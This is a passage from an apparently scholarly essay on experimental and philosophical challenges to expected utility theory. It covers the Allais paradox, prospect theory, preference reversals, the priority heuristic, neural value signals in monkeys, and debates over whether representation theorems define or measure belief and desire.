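Mosteller and Nogee offered players the same bets many times. A player accepted gradually more often as the prize rose, and they counted him as indifferent at the prize where he accepted half the time. They borrowed this idea from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who had used it to compare sensations such as the brightness of two lights. It fits the axioms poorly, because a person with a fixed preference for a bet should take it every time. Mosteller and Nogee acknowledged that their players were less consistent than von Neumann and Morgenstern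 had assumed.

They obtained a curve for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. Most of the students' curves flattened as the prizes grew, and most of the guardsmen's steepened. The Harvard Crimson reported that the students insisted on fair odds but the guardsmen did not.

Mosteller and Nogee tested the theory by using the curves to predict choices about new bets. Drawing the curves was not itself a test, as Adams pointed out, because the formula gives a utility for whatever prize a player accepts half the time. In one kind of new bet, the player faced two hands at once and won one prize for beating the weaker hand and a further prize for beating both. Mosteller and Nogee judged their predictions "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". The predictions were somewhat better than those made by assuming that players maximise expected money.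 This did not surprise Adams, because that assumption amounts to using a straight line for utility, whereas Mosteller and Nogee had fitted a curve to each player.

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, criticised the design more severely, objecting that Mosteller and Nogee had not systematically checked whether the utilities formed an interval scale. If four prizes have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, for example, a coin toss between the lowest and the highest should be exactly as good as one between the middle two. In addition, almost every choice was between gambling and not gambling, so any pleasure in gambling would distort the utility curve as much as possible.

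The design also assumed that players treat a one in six chance as one in six. If a player is indifferent at 30 cents, two explanations fit his choice. He could value 30 cents at 5 units of utility and take the chance of winning as one in six, or he could value it at 6 units, in proportion to its amount, and treat the chance as one in seven.

Davidson and colleagues ran their own experiment with 19 Stanford students in 1954, mostly having them choose between two gambles. They used a die with nonsense syllables on its faces to find an event that people considered exactly as likely as not. They concluded that interval measurement of utility is possible for some individuals under suitable circumstances. Davidson and Suppes repeated the exercise with seven music students, replacing money with classical records, which have no obvious order as sums of money do. But Moscati reports that many of these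 students' choices were intransitive.

Friedman, Savage and others cited the Harvard experiment as support for expected utility. It showed that the theory makes testable predictions, and that these were not far off for small stakes. But it revealed little about how the players decided. According to Adams, some seemed to follow rules for the whole session, such as avoiding long shots when they were short of funds, and evaluating each bet separately would not produce such a rule.

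### Allais's two choices

The gambles that Allais put to the Americans around the time of the Paris conference were a sharper test, because they do not require anyone to measure a utility curve. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives them in millions of French francs. The first choice is between A and B, and the second between C and D:

- A: 100 for certain.
- B: 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.
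- C: 100 with probability 0.11, and nothing with probability 0.89.
- D: 500 with probability 0.10, and nothing with probability 0.90.

Allais held that very prudent people choose A over B and D over C. If such a person maximises expected utility, the first choice implies

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

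The second choice implies

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100),

which contradicts the result of the first choice. The derivation does not assume anything about the shape of the utility function, so neither Bernoulli's logarithm nor the wiggly curve of Friedman and Savage can accommodate both choices.

The axiom that fails is independence. Let L be a lottery that gives 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. A is an 11% chance of 100 and an 89% chance of 100, and B is an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of 100. C and D are the same as A and B, except that the 89% chance gives nothing. By independence, the person should choose between 100 and L in the same way whatever the 89% chance gives.

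This diagnosis relies on treating an 11% chance of L as the same thing as B's single draw, which Mongin calls a crucial assumption. Someone could accept independence for gambles in stages but deny that such a gamble is as good as a single draw with the same overall chances. That person could choose A and D without inconsistency.

A defender of independence can also remove the conflict by counting disappointment as part of the outcome. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example from the economist Mark Machina in which this kind of redescription is hard to reject. A mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give it to either child directly. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", no utility function fits her preference, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities and cannot exceed both.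 If "Ben gets it after a fair toss" is a separate outcome, the violation disappears. An experiment therefore tests the axioms together with a description of what the subjects care about. Allais's choices refute expected utility when outcomes are described as amounts of money, which is how economists normally apply it.

Allais had a normative purpose. According to Mongin, he was concerned with the "rational man", not the "real man", and the paradox became known as an empirical refutation only from the late 1970s. Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) discusses a review of 81 experiments by Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko, *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2021). The review found Allais's pattern most often when the prizes were large and hypothetical and the middle prize was close to the top one. In some designs the opposite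 violation was more common. Either violation counts against expected utility, but a theory that predicts only Allais's pattern will predict choices poorly in those designs.

### Kahneman and Tversky's matching pairs

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, put hypothetical choices of this kind to students and university staff. The amounts in the table are in Israeli pounds, and a typical family then earned about 3,000 a month. Each gamble pays nothing in the cases not listed.

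| Safer option | Chose it | Riskier option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for certain | 82% | 33% chance of 2,500 and 66% chance of 2,400 | 18% |
| 34% chance of 2,400 | 17% | 33% chance of 2,500 | 83% |
| 3,000 for certain | 80% | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |
| 90% chance of 3,000 | 86% | 45% chance of 6,000 | 14% |
| 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 27% | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 73% |

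The first two rows have the same structure as Allais's choices. Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options in the first row gives the options in the second.

The next two rows offer the same prizes, but the chances of winning in one are a quarter of those in the other. With u(0) = 0, choosing 3,000 for certain implies u(3,000) > 0.80u(4,000). Choosing the 20% chance of 4,000 implies 0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000), and multiplying by four gives 0.80u(4,000) > u(3,000). No utility function satisfies both inequalities. The last two rows repeat the effect without a certain option, so an attraction to certainty cannot be the whole explanation. In each pair of problems, more than half of the respondents violated expected utility.

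Kahneman and Tversky also presented the choice in the fourth row as a two-stage game. There was a 75% chance that the game would end at once with nothing. Otherwise the player would receive either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, and had to choose between them before the game began. The overall chances are again 25% for the 3,000 and 20% for the 4,000, but now 78% of respondents chose the 3,000. They seem to have ignored the first stage, which both options share, as independence recommends. The result conflicts instead with the assumption that only the overall probabilities matter, axiom 3:C:b in the 1944 list, and can be explained without supposing that people take pleasure in gambling.

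Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility theory, assigns values to gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, instead of to total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe a value curve that flattens as gains or losses grow and is steeper for losses. The theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight, which is higher than the probability for unlikely outcomes and lower for likely ones.

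With the curve and weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a gain of x has value x to the power 0.88, and chances of 80%, 25% and 20% have weights of about 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26. The certain 3,000 is then worth about 1,150, and the 80% chance of 4,000 about 900. When both chances are divided by four, the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth about 334 and the 20% chance of 4,000 about 386. The order reverses, as it did for most respondents. The weights cause the reversal, because going from certainty to 80% reduces the weight by nearly 40%, while going from 25% to 20% reduces it by only about 10%.

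### When choosing and pricing disagree

Prospect theory keeps the assumption that a person has one ranking of the options. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence against that too. For *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they offered people pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The subjects first chose a bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each.

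If choices and prices express the same preferences, the bet a person chooses should also get the higher price. Many people chose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the long shot. The table gives the share of all pairs of bets on which the choice and the prices disagreed.

| People | Kind of price | Stakes | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
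|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real | 32.1% | 4.8% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Careless answers would split more evenly between the two kinds of disagreement. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether they reversed or were consistent, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

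Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people process information differently when they price bets and when they choose between them. To price a bet, a person starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards for the other features, usually by too little. A choice has no natural starting point. In the second experiment, the size of the possible wins affected prices but had almost no relation to choices, while the size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices. If both answers came from a single utility function, changing a prize should have affected both.

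Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their third experiment to exclude carelessness. They tested each of the 14 students alone, played the bets on a roulette wheel for money, and had the students answer everything three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last. One student interviewed in their research had three times chosen a nearly certain win of 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600, yet he priced the safe bet at 400 each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. In the interview transcript, which they published with the bids, he told Lichtenstein that he was satisfied with his bids and choices. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that they later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

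David Grether and Charles Plott brought the finding to other economists' attention in 1979, as Loomes and Pogrebna recount. They had set out to discredit it, and ran experiments to rule out explanations such as weak incentives, confusion about the task and a habit of bargaining when asked for a selling price. The reversals persisted, and Grether and Plott wrote that the results suggested that no optimisation principle of any sort lay behind even the simplest human choices. Collins and James (2015) confirm that the reversals survived these variations, but add that Grether and James Cox reduced them in 1996. Cox and Grether had people state prices in repeated auctions, so they may have learned to price the bets in line with their choices.

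Grether and Plott's conclusion goes further than the data. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. If each price is exactly as good to that person as the bet, then the long shot is as good as $6, which is better than $4, which is as good as the safe bet. Since the person chose the safe bet, these preferences form a cycle and violate transitivity. But the stated prices may not be the bets' true values to that person. In the usual procedure, the experimenter draws a random offer and buys the bet if the offer is at least as high as the stated price. An expected-utility maximiser does best by stating the true value, but Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that someone who violates independence may do better by stating another price, because the procedure is itself a lottery. The reversals could therefore violate independence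 rather than transitivity.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, separated the explanations by adding a fixed sum of money to each pair. Someone who prices the long shot at $6 but chooses $5 over it has overpriced it by the standard of their own choices. The paper attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to intransitive choices, and about two thirds to overpricing the long shot alone.

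So most of these people had a reasonably consistent ranking when they chose and a different one when they priced. An economist can apply the theorem to the choices alone, and then the prices don't refute it, but the utility function would no longer predict what people will pay, which was one of the main things economists wanted it for. The theorem also doesn't determine which of the two rankings is the person's preference relation.

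### Which numbers people look at

By 2000 economists and psychologists had many formulas that fitted choices better than expected utility, and most kept its general form, in which a person weights the value of each outcome by something like its probability and adds up the results. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people do nothing of the kind. For gambles with two possible gains, their rule has three steps:

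1. Compare the smallest gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the smallest gains. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, take the gamble whose minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum.

The rule involves no multiplication, and once the minimum gains have decided a choice, a larger maximum cannot reverse it. It still reproduces Allais's pattern. The smallest gains in A and B are 100 and 0, which differ by more than 50, a tenth of the largest gain, so the rule selects A at the first step. In C and D, both minimums are 0 and their probabilities differ by only one percentage point, so the rule goes to the third step and selects D. The three psychologists examined 14 of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, and the rule predicted the majority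 choice in all of them. Across four sets of gambles, 260 in all, it predicted 87% of the majority choices, more than prospect theory did with weights estimated on other data.

The rule can also lead to very bad choices. Someone following it would take 60 euros for certain over a 99% chance of 500, because the minimums differ by more than 50. Brandstätter and colleagues restricted the rule to difficult choices, where the expected values are not far apart, so a person must have some other way of recognising the easy ones.

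For the choices in the table above, prospect theory and the priority heuristic often give the same answer, so we can't tell them apart by counting choices. But they differ on what information a person needs, and in what order. Someone who weights each outcome by its probability has to look at everything, and would naturally move back and forth between a payoff and its probability within the same gamble. A person following the heuristic would first compare the two gambles' minimum payoffs, and stop if the difference was large enough.

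*Process Models Deserve Process Data* (Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen, 2008) tested these predictions on a computer screen that hid each payoff and each probability in a box. A box opened only while the mouse pointer was over it, so the program could record what people looked at, for how long and in what order. The heuristic correctly predicted some of the differences in how much attention people gave to the payoffs. But people often moved between a payoff and its own probability, which someone following the heuristic would have no reason to do. An eye-tracking study by Andreas Glöckner and Ann-Katrin Herbold in 2011 also found evidence against the heuristic, in people's choices and decision times as well as in their eye movements.

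The heuristic's defenders replied with the same type of data. Pachur, Hertwig, Gigerenzer and Brandstätter (2013), in *Testing Process Predictions of Models of Risky Choice*, derived numerical predictions for the heuristic and for a generic model that weights outcomes by probabilities. In their first experiment, the heuristic better predicted the direction of search, but neither model correctly predicted how often people looked at each item. In the second, people seemed to rely more on the heuristic for difficult choices and to make more trade-offs in easy ones. They concluded that people may switch between strategies.

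On balance, the evidence is against the priority heuristic as a general account of how people choose, though some people may use it some of the time. The evidence that people calculate is much weaker than the evidence against the heuristic. Someone who multiplies payoffs by probabilities would look from a payoff to its probability, but so would someone who reads a gamble from left to right to understand it. Glöckner and Herbold found little sign of deliberate arithmetic, and thought that their subjects combined payoffs and probabilities by a fast automatic process. Opening boxes with a mouse is also slower than reading, and may change how people search.

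### Neurons and the value of juice

Brain recordings seem to test the process claim more directly. If animals choose by comparing values on a common scale, some neurons should represent those values. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, looked for such neurons in monkeys that chose between two juices in varying amounts. Coloured squares on a screen showed which juice was on each side and how many drops the monkey would get, and the monkey chose by moving its eyes.

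Researchers can work out the relative value of two juices from a monkey's choices. Suppose that a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple, chooses four drops of apple over one of grape, and picks each about half the time when offered three drops of apple or one of grape. A drop of grape is then worth three of apple. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Some fired in proportion to the value of one of the offered juices. Others responded to the value of whatever the monkey chose, and would respond equally to one drop of grape and three of apple. A third group signalled which juice the monkey had chosen. Most of this activity did not depend on where the squares appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes.

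In 2008 the same two researchers had monkeys choose between three juices, offered in pairs. The exchange rates were consistent. If a drop of A was worth two of B, and a drop of B was worth two of C, then a drop of A was worth about four of C. A neuron's response to one juice generally did not depend on which other juice was available. These results fit transitivity, and would be expected if the monkeys assigned a value to each option separately and then compared the values.

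Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, argued that such data do not require a value signal. Researchers calculate value from an animal's choices, so anything in the brain that helps to produce those choices is likely to correlate with it. A better offer also attracts more attention, causes more excitement and leads to a more vigorous response, so neurons involved in any of these would appear to encode value. Hayden and Niv proposed instead that animals learn directly what to do in each situation. An animal could strengthen its tendency to pick grape juice whenever that turned out well, without storing how much grape juice is worth. This tendency would rise and fall with the calculated value, even though the animal never compares values. They also pointed to research on heuristics, which explains many human choices without a common scale of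 value.

Hayden and Niv's argument holds for correlational evidence. It applies the point about the three drinks machines to neurons, but here researchers can interfere with the mechanism. Ballesta, Shi, Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2020) did so in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causally Related to Economic Choices* by passing electric current into the region. A strong current made the monkeys' choices more erratic. A weak current biased them in the specific way expected under the value account. Padoa-Schioppa had found in 2009 that these neurons adapt to the range of amounts on offer, so the same increase in firing represents a larger step in value when a juice comes in a wider range of amounts. A weak current that adds the same firing for both juices should therefore favour the juice with the wider range, and the monkeys' choices shifted towards that juice.

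This is the best evidence so far that the signals contribute to the choice. The current could also affect a learned tendency to pick one juice, but Hayden and Niv's account would need an extra assumption to explain why the bias depends on the range. Other experiments show limits to the region's role. When Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues silenced part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, the rats still chose normally between familiar foods (2017), but had difficulty when they first had to work out a preference between new combinations (2020). This suggests that an animal may need to estimate values when the options are new and can rely on learned tendencies later.

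Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal Congruency Dominates Reward Value*, asked people to pick either the best or the worst item from a set. Activity in brain regions usually associated with value followed how well the items suited the task, so it rose for bad items when people were looking for the worst. De Martino and Cortese (2023), in *Goals, Usefulness and Abstraction in Value-Based Choice*, similarly treat value as something the brain constructs for the goal at hand. Padoa-Schioppa's group followed individual neurons in mice for up to 40 weeks and reported in 2024 that most kept encoding the same variable. But the mice had the same task throughout, so this stability does not rule out a signal that depends on the goal.

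Even a genuine value signal for juices need not be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The monkeys in the 2006 experiment faced no lotteries, and Padoa-Schioppa and Assad assumed that the value of a juice was proportional to its amount. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured something closer to the utility in the theorem. They found the amount of juice that a monkey considered as good as an even chance of a larger or smaller amount, and assigned it a utility halfway between the utilities of those two amounts. They repeated this procedure to draw a curve of utility against amount. They then gave the monkeys unexpected juice and recorded from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. The responses followed the slope of the curve, with an extra drop producing a larger response where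 the curve was steep than where it was flat. The result connects a brain signal with a utility curve measured from lotteries. It does not establish that the monkeys chose between the lotteries by averaging that signal, because the neurons were responding to juice that had already arrived.

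## Whether the theorem defines utility or measures it

Recordings of neurons can be evidence for or against a theory of utility only if utility is something inside the person or animal that chooses. On the constructive view, utility is only the numbers that represent preferences, so it is not inside the chooser. If tea has utility 1 for someone and milk has utility 0, "coffee has utility 0.6" means only that this person is indifferent between coffee and a lottery with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of milk. On the realist view, utility is the strength of a desire, which exists before the person chooses and helps to cause the choice. Preferences between lotteries measure that strength.

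For a realist, the choices of a frightened or confused person can give the wrong utilities, just as a thermometer in direct sunlight gives a wrong reading, so preferences reveal desires only under good conditions. For a constructivist, choices can't give the wrong utilities because there is no independent quantity to measure, and the only question is whether the person's preferences fit a utility function.

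Patrick Maher took the constructive view in 1993, describing probability and utility as "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, quotes the passage to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015, revised August 2025) treats the subject as a theory of beliefs and desires as much as a theory of choice. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* finds that decision theorists have seldom separated the problem of measuring beliefs and desires from the problem of justifying claims about what rational ones are like, though solving the first may not help with the second.

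### What the advice comes to

Suppose someone who prefers tea to milk is indifferent between coffee and a 60% chance of tea, but prefers a 25% chance of tea to a 50% chance of coffee, where each gamble otherwise gives milk. No utility function fits both answers. On the constructive view, "maximise expected utility" requires this person to change at least one answer, but doesn't specify which. They could decide that the 50% chance of coffee is better than the 25% chance of tea, or that coffee is only as good as a 45% chance of tea. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, if von Neumann's method defines utility, the claim that people ought to rank lotteries by expected utility reduces to the claim that their preferences ought to satisfy the axioms.

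On the realist view, the advice can be more specific. If the person's desire for coffee really has strength 0.6, on a scale where tea has 1 and milk has 0, then preferring the 25% chance of tea is the mistake.

A realist can criticise even someone who satisfies every axiom. Suppose the strengths of a person's desires are 1 for tea, 0.5 for coffee and 0 for milk, and the person is cautious, ranking lotteries by the average of the square roots of these strengths. Coffee scores about 0.71, so the person prefers it to a lottery with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of milk, which scores 0.6. A constructivist assigns coffee a utility of about 0.71 and finds nothing wrong with the choice. A realist who thinks people should maximise the average strength of satisfied desire must say that the person chose badly, because that average is 0.6 for the lottery and only 0.5 for coffee.

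The theorem does not support this criticism. A realist needs a separate argument that averaging is the right way to combine strengths of desire with probabilities. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* offers one. It takes probabilities and utilities as given and justifies a version of the rule by appeal to dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option that is sure to turn out better.

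The constructive advice has the opposite weakness. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* reports the objection that a theory on which utility merely measures preference requires only consistency, and so cannot restrict what people choose in new situations. The objection is right about new outcomes, but too strong for new lotteries over familiar ones. Someone who keeps the 0.6 for coffee can rank every lottery over the three drinks. If the café starts selling cocoa, though, nothing follows about cocoa until the person has some preference that involves it.

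*On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2016) concludes that the realist reading is better for describing people, but that the normative theory needs the constructive one. The example of the cautious tea drinker suggests why. One can defend the axioms as rules about preferences without measuring how strong a desire is, whereas the realist's advice requires both measuring the strength of desires and a reason to average those strengths.

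### Zynda's rival beliefs

Savage's theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences, so the same dispute arises about belief. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that an expected-utility maximiser's preferences also fit beliefs that break the rules of probability, if the person combines those beliefs with utilities differently.

Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, works through a version in which a belief number b = 9p + 1 replaces each probability p. Suppose someone's bets imply a probability of 0.6 that the Green candidate will win. Then Green's victory gets 6.4, Green's defeat gets 4.6 and a certainty gets 10. The numbers for victory and defeat add up to 11, whereas probabilities would add up to the number for certainty. The new rule multiplies the utility of each outcome by b − 1 instead of p, then adds up the results.

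Under the new rule, a ticket that gives tea if Green wins and milk otherwise is worth (6.4 − 1) × 1 + (4.6 − 1) × 0 = 5.4. Coffee for certain is worth (10 − 1) × 0.6, which is also 5.4. Under the ordinary rule, both are worth 0.6. Since b − 1 is always 9p, the new rule gives every option nine times its expected utility, so the two rules rank all options in the same order.

No choice between such options could support 0.6 over 6.4. Zynda accepted this. He thought we could prefer probabilities for practical reasons but treat only what all the rival representations share as real. He took this to be the order in which they rank events by how likely they seem to the person. On his view, it is a fact about the person that Green's victory seems more likely than Green's defeat, but not that it seems much more likely.

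Alan Hájek concluded, more critically, in 2008 that if the same preferences fit both kinds of belief, the theorem gives no reason to say that a rational person's beliefs obey the probability calculus. He considered the objection that the rival numbers are only another notation. His reply, which he called flat-footed, was that a function that is not additive is not a probability function, and that anyone who wants to include such functions should restate the doctrine.

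Elliott answers that beliefs are not numbers. Saying that rational beliefs are probabilistic can only mean that some probability function represents them accurately, and another function could represent them accurately too. The same holds for length. Two rods of 2 and 3 metres make 5 metres when laid end to end. If we instead record each length as 10 raised to the number of metres, the rods get 100 and 1,000, and we have to multiply to get 100,000 for the pair. Both calculations describe the same fact about the same rods. Physical laws that mention length would need rewriting to suit the new numbers, just as the rule for combining beliefs with utilities did.

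This reply could also support constructivism, since constructivists say that representations of the same preferences differ only in notation. Elliott therefore proposes a test under which two theories express the same thing if we can translate the first theory's belief numbers into the second's, and separately translate its utilities, so that matching beliefs and utilities always produce the same preferences. Each number must have the same translation whatever event or outcome it is assigned to.

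Zynda's numbers pass this test, because 0.6 always becomes 6.4 and the utilities don't change. But the person in the earlier example thinks the two candidates equally likely to win and values money one and a half times as much under a Green government. For this person to make the same bets as someone who gives Green a probability of 0.6, a prize with utility 1 has to become 1.2 if Green wins and 0.8 if Green loses. The number 1 would need two translations, so this is a different state of mind that happens to produce the same bets.

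Another rival combines beliefs with an attitude to risk. A person might believe only to degree 0.36 that Green will win, but weight any chance of the better prize by the square root of that belief, which is again 0.6. On the natural reading, Elliott counts this person as psychologically different from an expected-utility maximiser too, because the attitude to risk is a separate feature that could have been different.

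Elliott's test is a good answer to Zynda's example, and it also treats the geometric mean for the drinks as mere notation. It avoids Zynda's conclusion that only the order of beliefs is real, because a feature can be real without appearing in the same form on every scale. Adding lengths, for example, is meaningful even though the numbers on the power-of-ten scale do not add.

But the test also makes the realist's problem clearer, because some rival accounts really do differ, and preferences alone cannot show which is true of a given person. For example, if caution is a separate trait that could change while the desires stayed the same, the cautious tea drinker differs from someone whose desire for coffee has strength 0.71. Otherwise, the square roots are only another way of writing that strength.

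### Meacham and Weisberg's argument

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that such theorems can neither tell us what beliefs and desires are nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility. They write mainly about theorems like Savage's, but what they say about utility applies equally to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Their argument about what beliefs and desires are runs roughly as follows:

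1. A representation theorem establishes only that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, some probabilities and utilities reproduce them.
2. The person's actual beliefs and desires might not match those numbers.
3. Anyone who identifies the two therefore needs a further assumption, which must be either a factual claim about people or a definition.
4. No factual claim is both well supported and strong enough to do the job.
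5. A definition changes the subject.

Meacham and Weisberg use an example to show that the probabilities and utilities the theorem assigns to a person can fail to match that person's beliefs and desires. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes, an expected-utility maximiser, receives a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, and these no longer describe what he believes and wants. Anyone who objects that such a state is impossible is assuming a link between desire and preference that the theorem does not provide.

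The strongest factual claim would be that people's preferences satisfy the axioms and that the resulting numbers describe their minds. Allais's choices and the preference reversals count against this. So does the fact that many people will cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. One could reconcile this with the theory by assuming that these people strongly value proportional discounts. But if utility includes every impulse and bias that affects a choice, it is just the part of preference that belief doesn't explain, and everybody maximises it no matter what they choose.

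A weaker claim is that expected utility theory approximately describes people's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories of the same kind, such as prospect theory, describe them better. An even weaker claim is that if a person's preferences did satisfy the axioms, the utility numbers would describe that person's mind. But nobody has observed such a person, and they could have formed their preferences in many ways, including by a rule that uses no numbers.

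The remaining option is to define utility as whatever the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg accept that anyone may define a word as they please. But most people violate the axioms, so they would have no utilities in this sense. The word therefore could not help to explain what they do. Those who did have utilities would maximise them by definition, so advising them to do so would be pointless.

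A similar argument applies against using the theorem to justify the rule. The usual justification combines the theorem with the premise that preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. Together they imply only that people ought to have preferences that some utility function represents. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, a man called Jones pours a fine whisky down the sink, even though drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. He still meets the argument's requirements as long as his preferences as a whole could belong to some puritan who maximises expected utility.

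The intended conclusion also requires what Christensen calls Representation Accuracy, the premise that if the theorem assigns a person certain probabilities and utilities, these are the person's real beliefs and desires. As a factual claim about people nobody has observed, this premise is unsupported. As a definition, it makes the conclusion trivial. Someone might settle for the conclusion that people should choose as if they were maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this only repeats the premise that preferences should satisfy the axioms, so the theorem adds nothing to the argument.

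A constructivist can accept much of this. The repetition is harmless if the rule was only ever meant to express the axioms, and the theorem is still useful because it turns a long list of conditions into a calculation. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that even under the definition, the rule is not automatically true of everyone, because von Neumann's method fails for people who violate the axioms. In response to a similar proposal, Meacham and Weisberg argue that a rule that merely tells people to have utilities does not tell them which option to take, since any option maximises expected utility under some probabilities and utilities. This objection is fair for a single choice in isolation, but less so for someone who already has many settled preferences.

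Realists have a different reply, which is that all measurement of things we cannot observe directly relies on assumptions about how they affect things we can observe. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends von Neumann's method on this ground. The reply is correct, but different thermometers gave matching readings, whereas people's choices between Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets often implied a different ranking from the prices they put on them. Realists need more agreement than that, perhaps between choices and other kinds of evidence.

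The question is still disputed. Elliott (2015), in *Representation Theorems and the Grounds of Intentionality*, argues that the theorems have an important role in explaining what beliefs and desires are. Meacham and Weisberg favour what they call a modest approach, in which psychologists would find out what belief and desire are like. Philosophers would defend the rules of choice as they defend moral principles, by weighing them against judgements about cases.

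### A norm in place of a definition

Christensen rejects Representation Accuracy because beliefs do more than guide choices. A man who grows more confident that there is a stranger in his house grows more afraid, and an athlete who expects to fail may perform badly. Patients who are confident they have taken an effective drug often improve, even if they took a placebo. If one state of mind has all these effects, it is arbitrary to define it by its effect on preferences alone. Christensen also thinks that someone who had stopped caring about anything could still have beliefs. Much of this applies to desires, whose strength also affects hope, effort and disappointment.

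Christensen proposes keeping the argument for probabilistic beliefs but replacing the definition with a norm called Informed Preference. Under this norm, an ideally rational person would rather receive a prize if B happens than the same prize if A happens exactly when the person considers B more probable. Real people may fail to do this, so the norm allows for someone like Holmes after the blow but counts him as irrational. Christensen then argues that if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms and fit their beliefs in this way, those beliefs must be probabilities.

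Meacham and Weisberg show that degrees of belief can satisfy Informed Preference without being probabilities. The norm covers only comparisons between bets with the same prize, so it constrains only the order of the degrees of belief. For example, replacing every probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2 turns 0.6 into 0.5 and 0.4 into about −0.33. This keeps them in the same order, so a person with these degrees of belief would satisfy the norm, even though one is negative and they do not add up as probabilities should.

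A stronger norm could settle how strong the beliefs are by specifying how much a person should give up in one case to gain in another. The rule of maximising expected utility is the obvious candidate, but Christensen sees that assuming it would beg the question. His other argument uses a norm of intermediate strength for a "simple agent", who cares only about money and values each dollar equally. Christensen says that if this agent has a degree of belief of 2/3 in an event, the agent should regard a bet that wins $1 if the event happens and loses $2 otherwise as fair.

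Now suppose the agent has a degree of belief of 1/3 that it will rain and 1/3 that it will not. It should then regard as fair a bet that loses $2 if it rains and wins $1 if it stays dry, and another that loses $2 if it stays dry and wins $1 if it rains. Together the bets lose $1 whether or not it rains. Christensen takes this sure loss as a sign that the beliefs themselves are defective, in simple agents and in everyone else.

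This norm excludes the negative numbers, since no ordinary betting odds correspond to a belief of −0.33, but it assumes that a belief of 2/3 should go with odds of two to one. A defender of Zynda's numbers could write a matching norm on which a belief of 7 (9 × 2/3 + 1) goes with the same odds. Christensen's argument therefore supports probabilities as opposed to beliefs that really are incoherent, but it doesn't settle the choice between notations, which needs an account like Elliott's.

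### Economists and the mind

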